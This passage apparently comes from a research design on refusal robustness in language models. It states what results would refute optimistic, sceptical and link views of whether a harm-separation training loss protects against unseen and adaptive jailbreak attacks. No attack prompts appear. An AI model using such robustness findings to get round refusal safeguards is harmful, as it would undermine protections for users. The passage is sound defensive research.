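Finding no difference would refute a view only if the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference that matters. With 21 runs per group, the 95% interval would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would exclude a benefit of 3 points. With 8 runs per group, the interval would extend more than 3 points either side, so the same result would not exclude that benefit.

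The optimistic view would fail if the separation loss clearly increased d′ on matched requests but gave no meaningful protection beyond the placebo, and if removing linear harm information did not weaken refusals. The experiment should include models that start with a low d′, because defenders of the view could otherwise reply that separation was already so wide that increasing it made no difference.

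The sceptical view would be wrong if models trained with the separation loss resisted unseen and adaptive attacks better than the placebo group, without refusing more harmless requests, and if resetting their harm scores removed most of that advantage. If the advantage remained after the reset, it would not count against the sceptical view, because something other than separability would have produced it.

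The link view would be wrong if making the later layers respond more strongly to harm made the model more likely to refuse plain harmful requests but left its robustness unchanged. It would also be wrong if a wider gap protected models with a weak link as much as models with a strong one.
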